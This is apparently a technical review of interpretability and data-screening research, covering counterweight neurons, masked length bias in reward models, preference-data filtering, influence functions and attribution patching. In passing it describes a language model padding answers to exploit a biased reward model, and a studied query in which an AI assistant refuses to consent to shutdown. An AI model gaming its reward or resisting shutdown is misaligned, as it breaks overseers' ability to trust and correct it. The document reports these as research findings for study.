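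The researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. They measured the *margin*, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons, which they call the *core*. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the opposite statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

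For a statement x and its partner x′, let a(x) and a(x′) be the activations of a core neuron. The *dose* λ sets the neuron's activation as follows:

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between these two values and carries no information about which statement is true. Replacing the activation with any value v is therefore a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ.

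Ordinary ablation does not control this dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced data set gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose activations are close together. If doses vary this much between prompts, self-repair can look noisy even when every component responds in a fixed way.

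To measure what another component r contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose λ on statement x and record the margin.
2. Run the partner x′ with the core set to the same dose. This puts the core's activation equally far from m on the other side. Record r's activation.
3. Return to x with the core still at dose λ, replace r's activation with the recorded one, and measure the margin again.
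4. Subtract the second margin from the first.

The result, E(λ), is positive if r supports the correct verdict and negative if r opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term *own* is what r contributes from information that reaches it by other routes, and γ is how strongly r responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, which works against the core's signal, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

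They tested 81 *directions* downstream of the cores, most of them single neurons and the rest similar units within attention heads or layers. γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of them: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

The count of 68 shows that these directions respond to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 91 percent of the variance in the new measurements in Llama, 90 percent in Qwen, 80 percent in Gemma and 65 percent in Mistral. These results required separate own terms for true and false statements. With one shared term, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

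The new doses also lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. The response is therefore gradual and roughly proportional inside this range, which is hard to reconcile with a backup that switches on suddenly. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds for most directions.

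Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads that come after the main name movers, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The remaining head had a curved response because another counterweight was absorbing most of the core's influence on it. When the researchers included that counterweight in the intervention, the curve became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled.

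These results are strong evidence that much of the apparent self-repair on the two tasks is opposition that was already there. They do not overturn Rushing and Nanda's conclusion about ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, but they changed the core's signal without deleting it, and they accept that normalisation matters more when something is deleted.

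### Nearly invisible in the intact model

A single patching test on the intact model measures E(1), which equals own + γ. If own is close to −γ, the two terms almost cancel and the measured effect is close to zero. At λ = 0 the contribution is own, and at λ = −1 it is own − γ, about twice as large. The table applies the formula to two neurons, with values averaged over true and false statements.

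| Neuron | own | γ | E(1), intact model | E(0), core neutral | E(−1), core reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, neuron 8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |

The Llama neuron, which suppresses words such as "lie", is one of the study's main examples. Its contribution, here summed over true and false statements, rises from −0.10 in the intact model to about +0.04 at λ = −1. It reaches +0.25 only at λ = −7, far outside the range in which the law holds. The neuron's two terms have the same sign, so they reinforce each other in the intact model. A screen for components that support the verdict would drop the neuron, but one that ranked effects by absolute size could keep it.

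The Mistral neuron is a real example of near-cancellation. Its contribution rises from 0.002 to about 0.19 when the core is reversed, which is 7 or 8 percent of the remaining margin. If the neuron's effect per unit of activation stays roughly constant, its activation must differ little between true and false statements in the intact model. A correlational screen comparing the two kinds of statement would then also miss the neuron, although steering with it would still change the answer. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether contributions change because the components' own activations change or because later components respond to them differently.

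Such close matches seem uncommon. Thirteen directions in the study have a γ larger than 0.05 in absolute value, and this neuron is the only one whose own term almost exactly offsets its γ. Many of the strongest counterweights are easy to see in the intact model because they push against the verdict, including one in Qwen that lowers the margin by about 2.9.

### The pill example inside a network

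The core, a counterweight and the verdict have the same causal structure as the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis in Hesslow's example. The core supports the correct verdict by one path and opposes it by another, through the counterweight. An experiment that changes only the core measures the sum of these two effects. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the effects are far from cancelling completely. Unlike the pill, whose total effect is zero, the core has a total effect so large that any reasonable causal screen would find it. A screen is most likely to miss the components that respond to the core.

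A network is also much easier to experiment on than a person. Three different causal graphs can explain the same data about pills, pregnancy and thrombosis, and no trial can give women the pill and also control whether they become pregnant. In a network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every connection, can read every activation and can combine any number of interventions. To measure the effect of one component without another that offsets it, they can change the first and hold the second at its original activation, though it is hard to know which of millions of components to hold fixed.

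Ablating one component is the right way to test whether the network can do without it. It does not measure the component's direct effect or show what the component would contribute if another part of the network changed, and it can miss two components that have the same function. In Gemma, which has two core neurons, setting both to λ = −3 made 10 of 12 opposing directions support the verdict, while setting either one alone did so for only 3.

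Ahmad and colleagues' results give no estimate of how many components single ablations miss in general. Their main experiments cover one kind of question and a single answer token, and they chose the directions in advance because the model's weights linked them to words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". The law does not require counterweights to have such links, so this choice was itself a screen that would have missed any counterweights without them.

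## Filtering data for reward models and for tracing training examples

A reward model can have a masked bias, which comes to light only when developers train a language model against it. Take an invented example. Human raters prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers. The language model that wrote the answers pads them when it doesn't know the facts, so longer answers in the data tend to be less accurate. Let U be an answer's inaccuracy, X its length and Y its rating, where U and X each have a variance of one:

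X = 0.6U + e₁

Y = 0.3X − 0.5U + e₂

The masking formula from the drug example gives a covariance between length and rating of 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0. A screen that looks for biases by correlating answer features with ratings therefore drops length.

A reward model that can judge both length and accuracy still learns the score 0.3X − 0.5U. If one standard deviation of length is 100 words, adding 200 words at the same accuracy raises the score by 0.6, as much as making the answer 1.2 standard deviations more accurate. Padding is usually easier than improving accuracy, so a language model trained to get high scores may write longer answers that are no more accurate. Length would then no longer be a sign of ignorance, which it was in the data.

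The bias also grows as the reward model gets better at judging accuracy. A reward model that could not judge accuracy at all would give length no weight. In a linear fit, the weight on length would be 0.12 if the model's estimate of inaccuracy contained as much noise as signal, and the full 0.3 if the estimate were perfect.

Making the reward independent of length would not help here. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length and penalise a reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. They acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for length to have no effect. If all the variables in the example are Gaussian, the biased score 0.3X − 0.5U is already independent of length, so it gets no penalty. A reward model that judged accuracy alone would be penalised, because its scores would have a correlation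 of −0.6 with length. This case cannot arise in the causal graph they use, where the parts of an answer that length does not affect are independent of length.

### Neurons that correlate with a bias

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for biases inside the reward model. They start from five features of an answer: its length, its word overlap with the question, and its numbers of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold passages. Their method has four steps:

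1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and record every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between each neuron and each feature. This is the correlation between their ranks, so it detects any steadily rising or falling relationship.
3. For each feature, select the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations, and tune how many to select on the same 500 examples.
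4. When scoring new answers, hold the selected neurons at their median activations.

The ranking in step 2 does not use preferences, so the masking in the example would not hide a neuron that tracks length. But somebody has to list length as a feature first, and the ranking finds no neurons for a bias that nobody has thought of. It would also miss a neuron that is most active for answers of medium length.

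The method removed little of the length bias in FsfairX, one of the two reward models in the study. FsfairX chose correctly in 95.1 percent of pairs where the better answer had more characters, but in only 77.9 percent where it had fewer. Holding about 1,900 neurons fixed raised the lower figure to 78.0 percent. Subtracting from the score for every character raised it to 85.1 percent, but lowered accuracy on the other pairs by 1.7 percentage points. Much of the bias must therefore come from something other than the selected neurons. They may have been too few, or they may reflect length without affecting the score much. Most of them were in early layers, where autoencoder latents, at least, tend to reflect the input more than they control the output.

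The other reward model, GRM, had almost no gap between the two groups of pairs to begin with. Shinoda and colleagues used it to label training data for language models, with and without about 21,000 neurons held fixed. Holding the neurons fixed raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general instructions, from 47.5 to 50.1 percent, but lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 57.2 to 56.6 percent.

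### Rewriting the answers

A direct way to test for a bias is to change one attribute of an answer and score it again. In the invented example, long and short answers have the same average score, but adding 100 words to any answer without changing its accuracy raises its score by 0.3. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, RATE (Reber and colleagues, 2024), which uses rewritten answers to estimate an attribute's effect on the reward. A language model that lengthens an answer may also tidy its wording. To correct for this, RATE rewrites twice and compares a rewrite with a second rewrite instead of with the original, so that both have similar side effects.

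Rewriting still requires a list of attributes to test. He et al. generate this list from pairs of answers to the same question. A language model, the explainer, proposes behaviours that are stronger in the higher-scoring answer. Another step adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both rewrites. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers it. He et al. then train the explainer to prefer proposals that pass.

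Most plausible explanations fail this test, even when they fit the observed scores. For FsfairX, 36 percent of GPT-4o's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 48 percent of those from a trained 4-billion-parameter explainer.

Working pair by pair partly avoids masking. In the invented example, the longer answer gets the higher score in half of the pairs, so the explainer could propose length as an explanation for those pairs, and the rewrites would confirm it. But the explainer would never propose a behaviour that both answers always share, such as a polite tone.

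Some real causes may also fail the removal test. About 17 percent of the trained explainer's proposals for FsfairX raised the score when added but did not lower it when removed. This could happen if something else in the answer has the same effect as the removed behaviour, just as a backup component can hide the effect of an ablation. He and colleagues use proposals that failed either test as their examples of bad proposals, so training may teach the explainer to stop proposing such causes.

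In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to resist biases without identifying them first. They ask a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then have it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs, with the better version labelled as preferred. It also trains on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Neither answer helps with the unrelated question, so the reward model learns not to favour one for being longer or better formatted. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent.

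The tie labels would work against the length bias in the example even though length doesn't correlate with the ratings. But the list of good attributes is also a screen. If the language model leaves out an aspect of quality, the reward model gets no pairs that isolate that aspect.

### Which preference pairs to keep

Developers also filter the preference data. They train most reward models on the assumption that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The *margin* of a labelled pair is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. A large margin means the scoring model gives the label a high probability, and a negative margin means it scores the rejected answer higher.

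Suppose one answer in the length example is 1.2 standard deviations more accurate than another but 250 words shorter. An annotator who checks the facts chooses the more accurate answer. The biased reward model gives this pair a margin of 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.15, which implies a 46 percent chance that raters would choose the more accurate answer. The pair is a useful test of a filter because it could help correct the length bias.

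Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, would discard it, because they keep the pairs with the largest margins. They reason that errors in the labels make a model learn preferences that are too weak, and that labels with large margins are less likely to be wrong. They train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model π still defines an *implicit reward*, which is high for answers that training has made more probable than they were under the starting model π₀:

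implicit reward = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here β is a constant. Deng and colleagues calculate one margin from a reward model and another from the implicit reward of a small model, convert each to a probability p that the label is right, and combine the two:

p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the result is 0.5, so a low margin from one source can exclude a pair that the other source strongly favours. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

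| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest margins, reward model | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Margins near zero, reward model | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative margins, reward model | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest margins, implicit reward | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Most negative margins, implicit reward | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
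| Largest combined probability | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The combined filter did well on all three tasks, while each margin on its own did worse than random selection on one of them. Pairs with very negative margins clearly did harm as a group, presumably because many of their labels are wrong. The group may still include a minority of pairs like the one above, in which the label is right and the scoring model is wrong, but a margin does not distinguish them from labelling errors.

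*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends the opposite: keeping the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, because DPO learns more from them. A pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−m), where m is its margin. This weight falls from 0.50 at a margin of zero to 0.05 at a margin of 3. Negative margins rank first, so the pair with the margin of −0.15 would probably be kept, along with many mislabelled pairs.

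This filter discards pairs that are easy for the scoring model, but some of those pairs seem to be useful for training. Qi and colleagues used it to select a tenth of each of four datasets, then trained reward models on the selected pairs. Overall accuracy was higher than with a random tenth for all four datasets, but accuracy on reasoning questions was lower for three of them, by 0.6, 2.0 and 5.7 points. This may be because correct and incorrect solutions to a problem often get very different scores, so the filter removes many of the pairs that help the reward model judge reasoning.

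Both papers report cases in which the selected pairs gave better results than the full dataset. They conflict less directly than they seem to, because they used different scoring models, trained different language models and kept different numbers of pairs. Deng and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the reward model's margins and the implicit margins for the same pairs, so a pair with a small margin by one measure may have a large margin by another.

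A margin also ignores how good the answers are. Two answers rated 9.0 and 8.5 have the same margin as two rated 2.0 and 1.5. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, separate these cases by using the average score as well as the spread. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on a third of a dataset at a time with SimPO, a relative of DPO. The model's AlpacaEval win rate was 25.2 percent when the answers were good and similar in quality, 5.2 percent when they were poor and similar in quality, and 4.2 percent when they differed greatly in quality. Training on the full dataset gave 17.5 percent. With DPO, training on the good answers gave 17.7 percent, slightly less than the 18.2 percent from the full dataset. Keeping only good answers would discard any pair in which both answers are bad but one is much more dangerous.

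All three groups judged their filters by how well models trained on the remaining pairs performed. None of these comparisons measures what share of the informative pairs a filter drops. A model can improve because the filter removed many bad pairs, even if it removed some of the best ones too.

### Agreement with other models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, come closer to measuring the loss because they also checked rejected pairs. They collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the automatic stage, one filter keeps a pair if the best current reward model gives the chosen answer a probability above 0.5, and sends the rest to language models for a new judgement. Another filter uses a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. It keeps a pair if the original label agrees with the gold model and with either the language models or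 the best current reward model.

People then judged samples of pairs whose labels the filter kept and pairs whose labels it reversed. They agreed with the filter's decision at these rates:

| Reward models used as the filter | Label kept | Label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best current model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best current model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

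With the best filter, people sided with the original label in 8 percent of the reversed pairs. If that rate held for all 14 million pairs left out of the main dataset, about 1.1 million had correct labels. With the two older models, 40 percent of the reversals were wrong. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Models that share a bias will agree with one another and disagree with a careful annotator, so the accurate but shorter answer from the length example could easily end up among the wrong reversals.

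The rejected pairs also contained useful information. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 with unfiltered data and 79.0 with filtered data. It rose to 83.0 when Liu and colleagues put rejected pairs back with their labels reversed. When they filtered without any human labels, the score was only 74.2.

An earlier stage of the same pipeline looks for pairs that the reward model gets wrong. For each human-labelled pair that the current reward model misjudges, it retrieves up to eight similar pairs for relabelling, and fewer for pairs that the model judges correctly with confidence. This should recover some pairs that an agreement filter would lose, provided that people have already labelled similar ones.

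### Influence and gradient similarity

Margins describe a pair of answers, whereas an *influence function* estimates what a training example does to the model. It asks how the loss on a test example z′ would change if a training example z had slightly more weight in training:

influence = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients measure how each example's loss changes with the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. A negative influence means the training example reduces the test loss. *Gradient similarity* leaves out H and multiplies the two gradients, which takes much less computation.

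Accounting for the curvature of the loss can reverse a ranking based on gradient similarity. Suppose a model has two parameters, the test gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives A an estimated benefit of 2 and B a benefit of 1. If the loss has a curvature of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, dividing by curvature changes the estimates to 0.2 and 1, so B ranks first.

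In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) compared the two scores on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They ranked the pairs by their average effect on 100 validation pairs, removed some from one end of the ranking, retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. The two rankings agreed strongly on the worst examples but barely more than chance on the best ones.

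Retraining is a causal test, and here it showed that gradient similarity, the simpler score, identified the more important set of helpful examples. Removing the top 30 percent of examples by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30 percent by influence reduced it to about 56 percent. A researcher who treated influence as the truth would have wrongly concluded that gradient similarity misses most of the helpful examples.

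The evidence on harmful examples is weaker. Removing the worst 10 percent of examples by influence raised accuracy by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that gradient similarity does no better than random removal for harmful examples and suggest that curvature matters more for them. But with 1,000 test pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval around each accuracy is about 3 points in either direction, too wide to distinguish two methods that largely agree on which examples to remove. The study covers one small dataset, so its results may not hold for other preference data.

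### A shortlist based on shared words

Researchers also use influence functions to find the training text behind a particular response. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. This is hard because every candidate sequence needs its own gradient. Computing gradients for all the training text would take as much computation as training the model, and a simple search would repeat this for every response studied.

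Their first solution was a shortlist. They scored each training sequence by the words it shares with the prompt and response, which they call the query, and computed influence only for the 10,000 highest scores. In effect, the score adds up a weight for each token that appears in both texts:

weight = log((C − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

Here C is the number of sequences in the collection and n is the number that contain the token. In a collection of a million sequences, a token found in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Sharing one such rare token therefore counts about as much as sharing 13 of the common ones.

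Grosse and colleagues recognised that this shortlist would miss some of the most interesting influences, which link texts with a similar theme but few words in common. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were barely related to it in meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, learns that its crew has to leave, and a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. So word overlap is a better screen for the small model than for the large one, and a researcher who used it for both might miss that the larger model generalises more abstractly.

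Their alternative, *query batching*, searches without a shortlist and shares the work between queries:

1. Compute the gradient of each query and multiply it by the inverse of an approximation to H.
2. Compress the results and keep hundreds of them in memory.
3. Compute the gradient of one training sequence, multiply it by every stored query to get all the influences at once, and then discard it.
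4. Repeat step 3 for the next sequence.

This works because a training sequence's gradient does not depend on the query. The compression replaces each large matrix with the product of two thin ones. For instance, a 10,000 by 40,000 matrix has 400 million entries, but a rank-32 version needs only 1.6 million. Grosse and colleagues found that compressing to this rank caused negligible error.

Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain ten as influential as the ten best on the shortlist. For a single query, the shortlist therefore needs about 500 times fewer gradients. For 500 queries with separate shortlists, the two methods need about the same number, and the unfiltered search also finds influences that don't depend on shared words. They then searched at least 10 million sequences. This was still only a fraction of the training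 text, so they probably missed some sequences more influential than any they found, but a search that ignores word overlap does not systematically exclude abstract connections.

### Influence estimates in late 2026

A high influence score doesn't prove that a training sequence shaped the response. Grosse and colleagues noted that influence functions in neural networks match the results of retraining poorly and better describe small changes around the trained model. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions under controlled conditions. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They then selected test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence scores led back to the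 sentences.

The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction, using the best method for each construction. For reflexive words such as "himself", only 30 percent did. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods. K-FAC, which is closely related to the approximation Grosse and colleagues used, was the most reliable overall.

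Ranking by shared words did better than influence only on reflexives. It recovered the reflexive sentences perfectly, since the right and wrong test sentences differ in just one word, such as "himself" or "herself". It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the remaining two and on facts. A word-overlap shortlist would therefore lose little for reflexives but could lose much more elsewhere.

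Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, for example Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both. The sentences with only one name may help the model learn the fact indirectly, or they may only resemble the question. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without a fact, they removed the sentences that mentioned both names, as well as those that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. Because they removed both kinds together, their results cannot show how much the single-name sentences contributed.

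A 2026 study by Dai and colleagues tested indirect evidence on its own, across 15 grammatical constructions. The study removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing the same number of random sentences. Influence scores had therefore found real causes that a search for the construction would have missed.

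## Measuring and reducing what a screen drops

The most direct way to find out what a screen drops is to run the causal test on a random sample of its rejects. If a share q of the rejects are real causes and the test always recognises them, the chance that n random rejects include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

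In a pool the size of OpenAI's, with 2.1 million latents, the screen keeps 1,000 latents and rejects the other 2,099,000. If a researcher steers with 1,000 random rejects and none has any effect, the upper bound on the share of rejects that are causes is about 0.3 percent, which allows about 6,300 missed causes. If tests on the kept latents had confirmed ten causes, those ten could be all the causes in the pool or only 0.2 percent of them. Lowering the bound to fewer than ten missed causes would take about 543,000 tests, a quarter of the pool.

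Errors in the test also affect the estimate. If the test detects only three causes in four, the bound rises to 0.4 percent, or 8,400 misses. If it wrongly passes 5 percent of latents that do nothing, it will pass about 50 of the 1,000 rejects, which scales up to about 105,000 false misses. Each apparent miss therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

### Getting more from the same number of tests

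One improvement is to stratify the sample by dividing the rejects into groups and sampling each separately. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about five of the 10,000 latents just below the cutoff, where misses are most likely. Suppose the researcher instead tests 500 of those and 500 of the rest, and again finds no effects. Then at most about 60 causes remain just below the cutoff, so lowering it would add few causes. The drawback is a weaker overall bound of about 12,500. If 5 of the first 500 had shown effects, the estimate for that group would be 100 missed causes, and lowering the cutoff would be worthwhile.

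For ablation, the researcher can also leave out latents that are never active on the test prompts, since zeroing a latent that is already zero changes nothing. If only 50,000 latents are active, including all 1,000 kept ones, the same clean sample limits the misses to about 150. This shortcut doesn't work for steering, because adding an inactive latent can change the output.

A third option is to ask only whether the screen has missed a large effect. Kramár and colleagues do this by patching random subsets of the rejects. For each reject, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't, so every intervention provides some information about every reject. They then calculate the smallest effect size they can rule out for all the rejects at once, at a chosen confidence level.

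The method assumes that components' effects roughly add up when researchers patch them together. Even if they do, the other components in each subset add noise. With N rejects and m subsets, the standard error of each estimate is √(N/m) times the typical (root-mean-square) effect of a reject. For 2,099,000 rejects and 1,000 subsets, it is 46 times the typical effect. After correcting for testing so many rejects, the check can rule out only effects at least about 300 times the typical one. That may be enough if nearly all the rejects have almost no effect.

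### What other screens can miss

A different first step can recover some causes that marginal correlation drops, but each alternative has gaps of its own.

| First step | What it requires | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | Access to the network's gradients | Causes whose paths nearly cancel, or whose effects appear only under large changes |
| Conditional score | A suitable set of variables to hold fixed | Causes that act through one of those variables, and pairs like the two coins |
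| Interventions on random groups | Many simultaneous changes | Redundant causes that land in different groups |
| Interventions on related components | A guess about which components belong together | Causes that oppose each other within a group |

Attribution is the most practical replacement in a neural network, because it scores every component after a few passes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain when its estimates fail. If patching changes a component's activation by δ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, then:

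true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term on the right depends on how the whole downstream network responds to the change. Zhang and Wang found that this response was almost uncorrelated with the curvature at the component itself, so a correction based only on local curvature made the estimates worse. One more backward pass computes the network-level term. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score that is high when the estimate is unreliable.

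For example, a GPT-2 attention head that helps complete sentences with the right name ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its warning score was 1.32, above the recommended threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The score should also be high for many components whose paths nearly cancel, because it divides by an estimate close to zero. But irrelevant components also have small estimates, so they can get high scores too. In Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89 percent of the seriously wrong estimates, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of the flags were right.

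The correction assumes a fairly small change. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important components from 22 to 47 percent. Splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18 percent. Guo and colleagues found that uncorrected attribution also failed for large changes when they steered with autoencoder latents. For steps of one standard deviation, attribution identified the strongest latent in all 28 combinations of model and task. At five times each latent's maximum activation, it did so in only 5, with 3.3 expected by chance.

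Despite these failures, attribution usually misses few important components when the changes are moderate. On the GPT-2 name task, its top 20 heads included 95 percent of the true top 20. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution missed only a small minority of the important components in Pythia-12B.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Exact patching shows how wrong an estimate was, and that error can help to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, published in October, use this idea in two ways. The first works on a single prompt and, in their main experiments, makes 256 exact measurements per layer:

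1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this pilot sample of 64 and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this correction reduced the average error on three tasks by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same computing time only on exact measurements of the largest estimates. The correction works because the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign, but it depends on the representative pilot. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled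 in one.

This version barely changes which components a screen keeps. Adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order from lowest to highest, although it can change which are furthest from zero. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

The second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error, and a component's error on one set of prompts closely matched its error on another. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in two Qwen models. For each of three tasks, they made 1,600 exact measurements per model and used them to correct the heads' average effects on that task. On the fact-completion task, the correction reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent. Averaging the same measurements directly,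 without attribution, gave at least 5.8 times more error than the correction.

On the name task, the correction raised the error in one model by 52 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection bias. They had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not be typical. Choosing what to measure is also a screen. On the fact task, they measured only 13 to 18 percent of heads, so a head whose estimate is always too small may never be corrected.

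### Testing components in groups

Testing rejects in groups can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose a researcher divides the 2,099,000 rejects at random into 2,099 groups of 1,000 and tests each group, then repeatedly halves any group that has an effect and tests the halves. Finding one cause within a group takes about 20 further tests, so finding ten causes in different groups takes about 2,300 tests in all. This assumes that the network still works normally with 1,000 changes at once and that small effects don't add up to hide a large one.

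Random grouping makes it unlikely that two opposing causes will hide each other, because any two latents have only about a 1 in 2,100 chance of sharing a group. But two latents that can substitute for each other are just as unlikely to share a group, and when they are in separate groups, neither group shows an effect.

Finding redundant causes requires guessing which components belong together. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing one unit that helps distinguish function words from content words hardly changed a language model's predictions, because many other units carry the same information. It recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once. But a group of related components can include some that oppose each other, such as the counterweights that respond to a network's truth signal. Testing smaller subsets as well as the whole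 group would reveal them.

The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so testing all of them is practical only for small groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Different subsets could often explain the same answer when the model's confidence was low, and less often when it was high. In one of the paper's studies, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A sample of components the screen rejected can therefore look inactive under one intervention and active under another.

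### Causal discovery from interventions alone

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes a method that does not screen for correlation first. It can find the pill's direct effect on thrombosis even when the indirect effect through pregnancy cancels it exactly. The method starts by changing each variable alone and recording what else changes. Changing the pill affects pregnancy but not thrombosis, and changing pregnancy affects thrombosis, so the method treats the pill as a possible cause of thrombosis. It then changes the pill again while holding pregnancy fixed. The direct harm now appears, so the method keeps the arrow from the pill to thrombosis in the graph.

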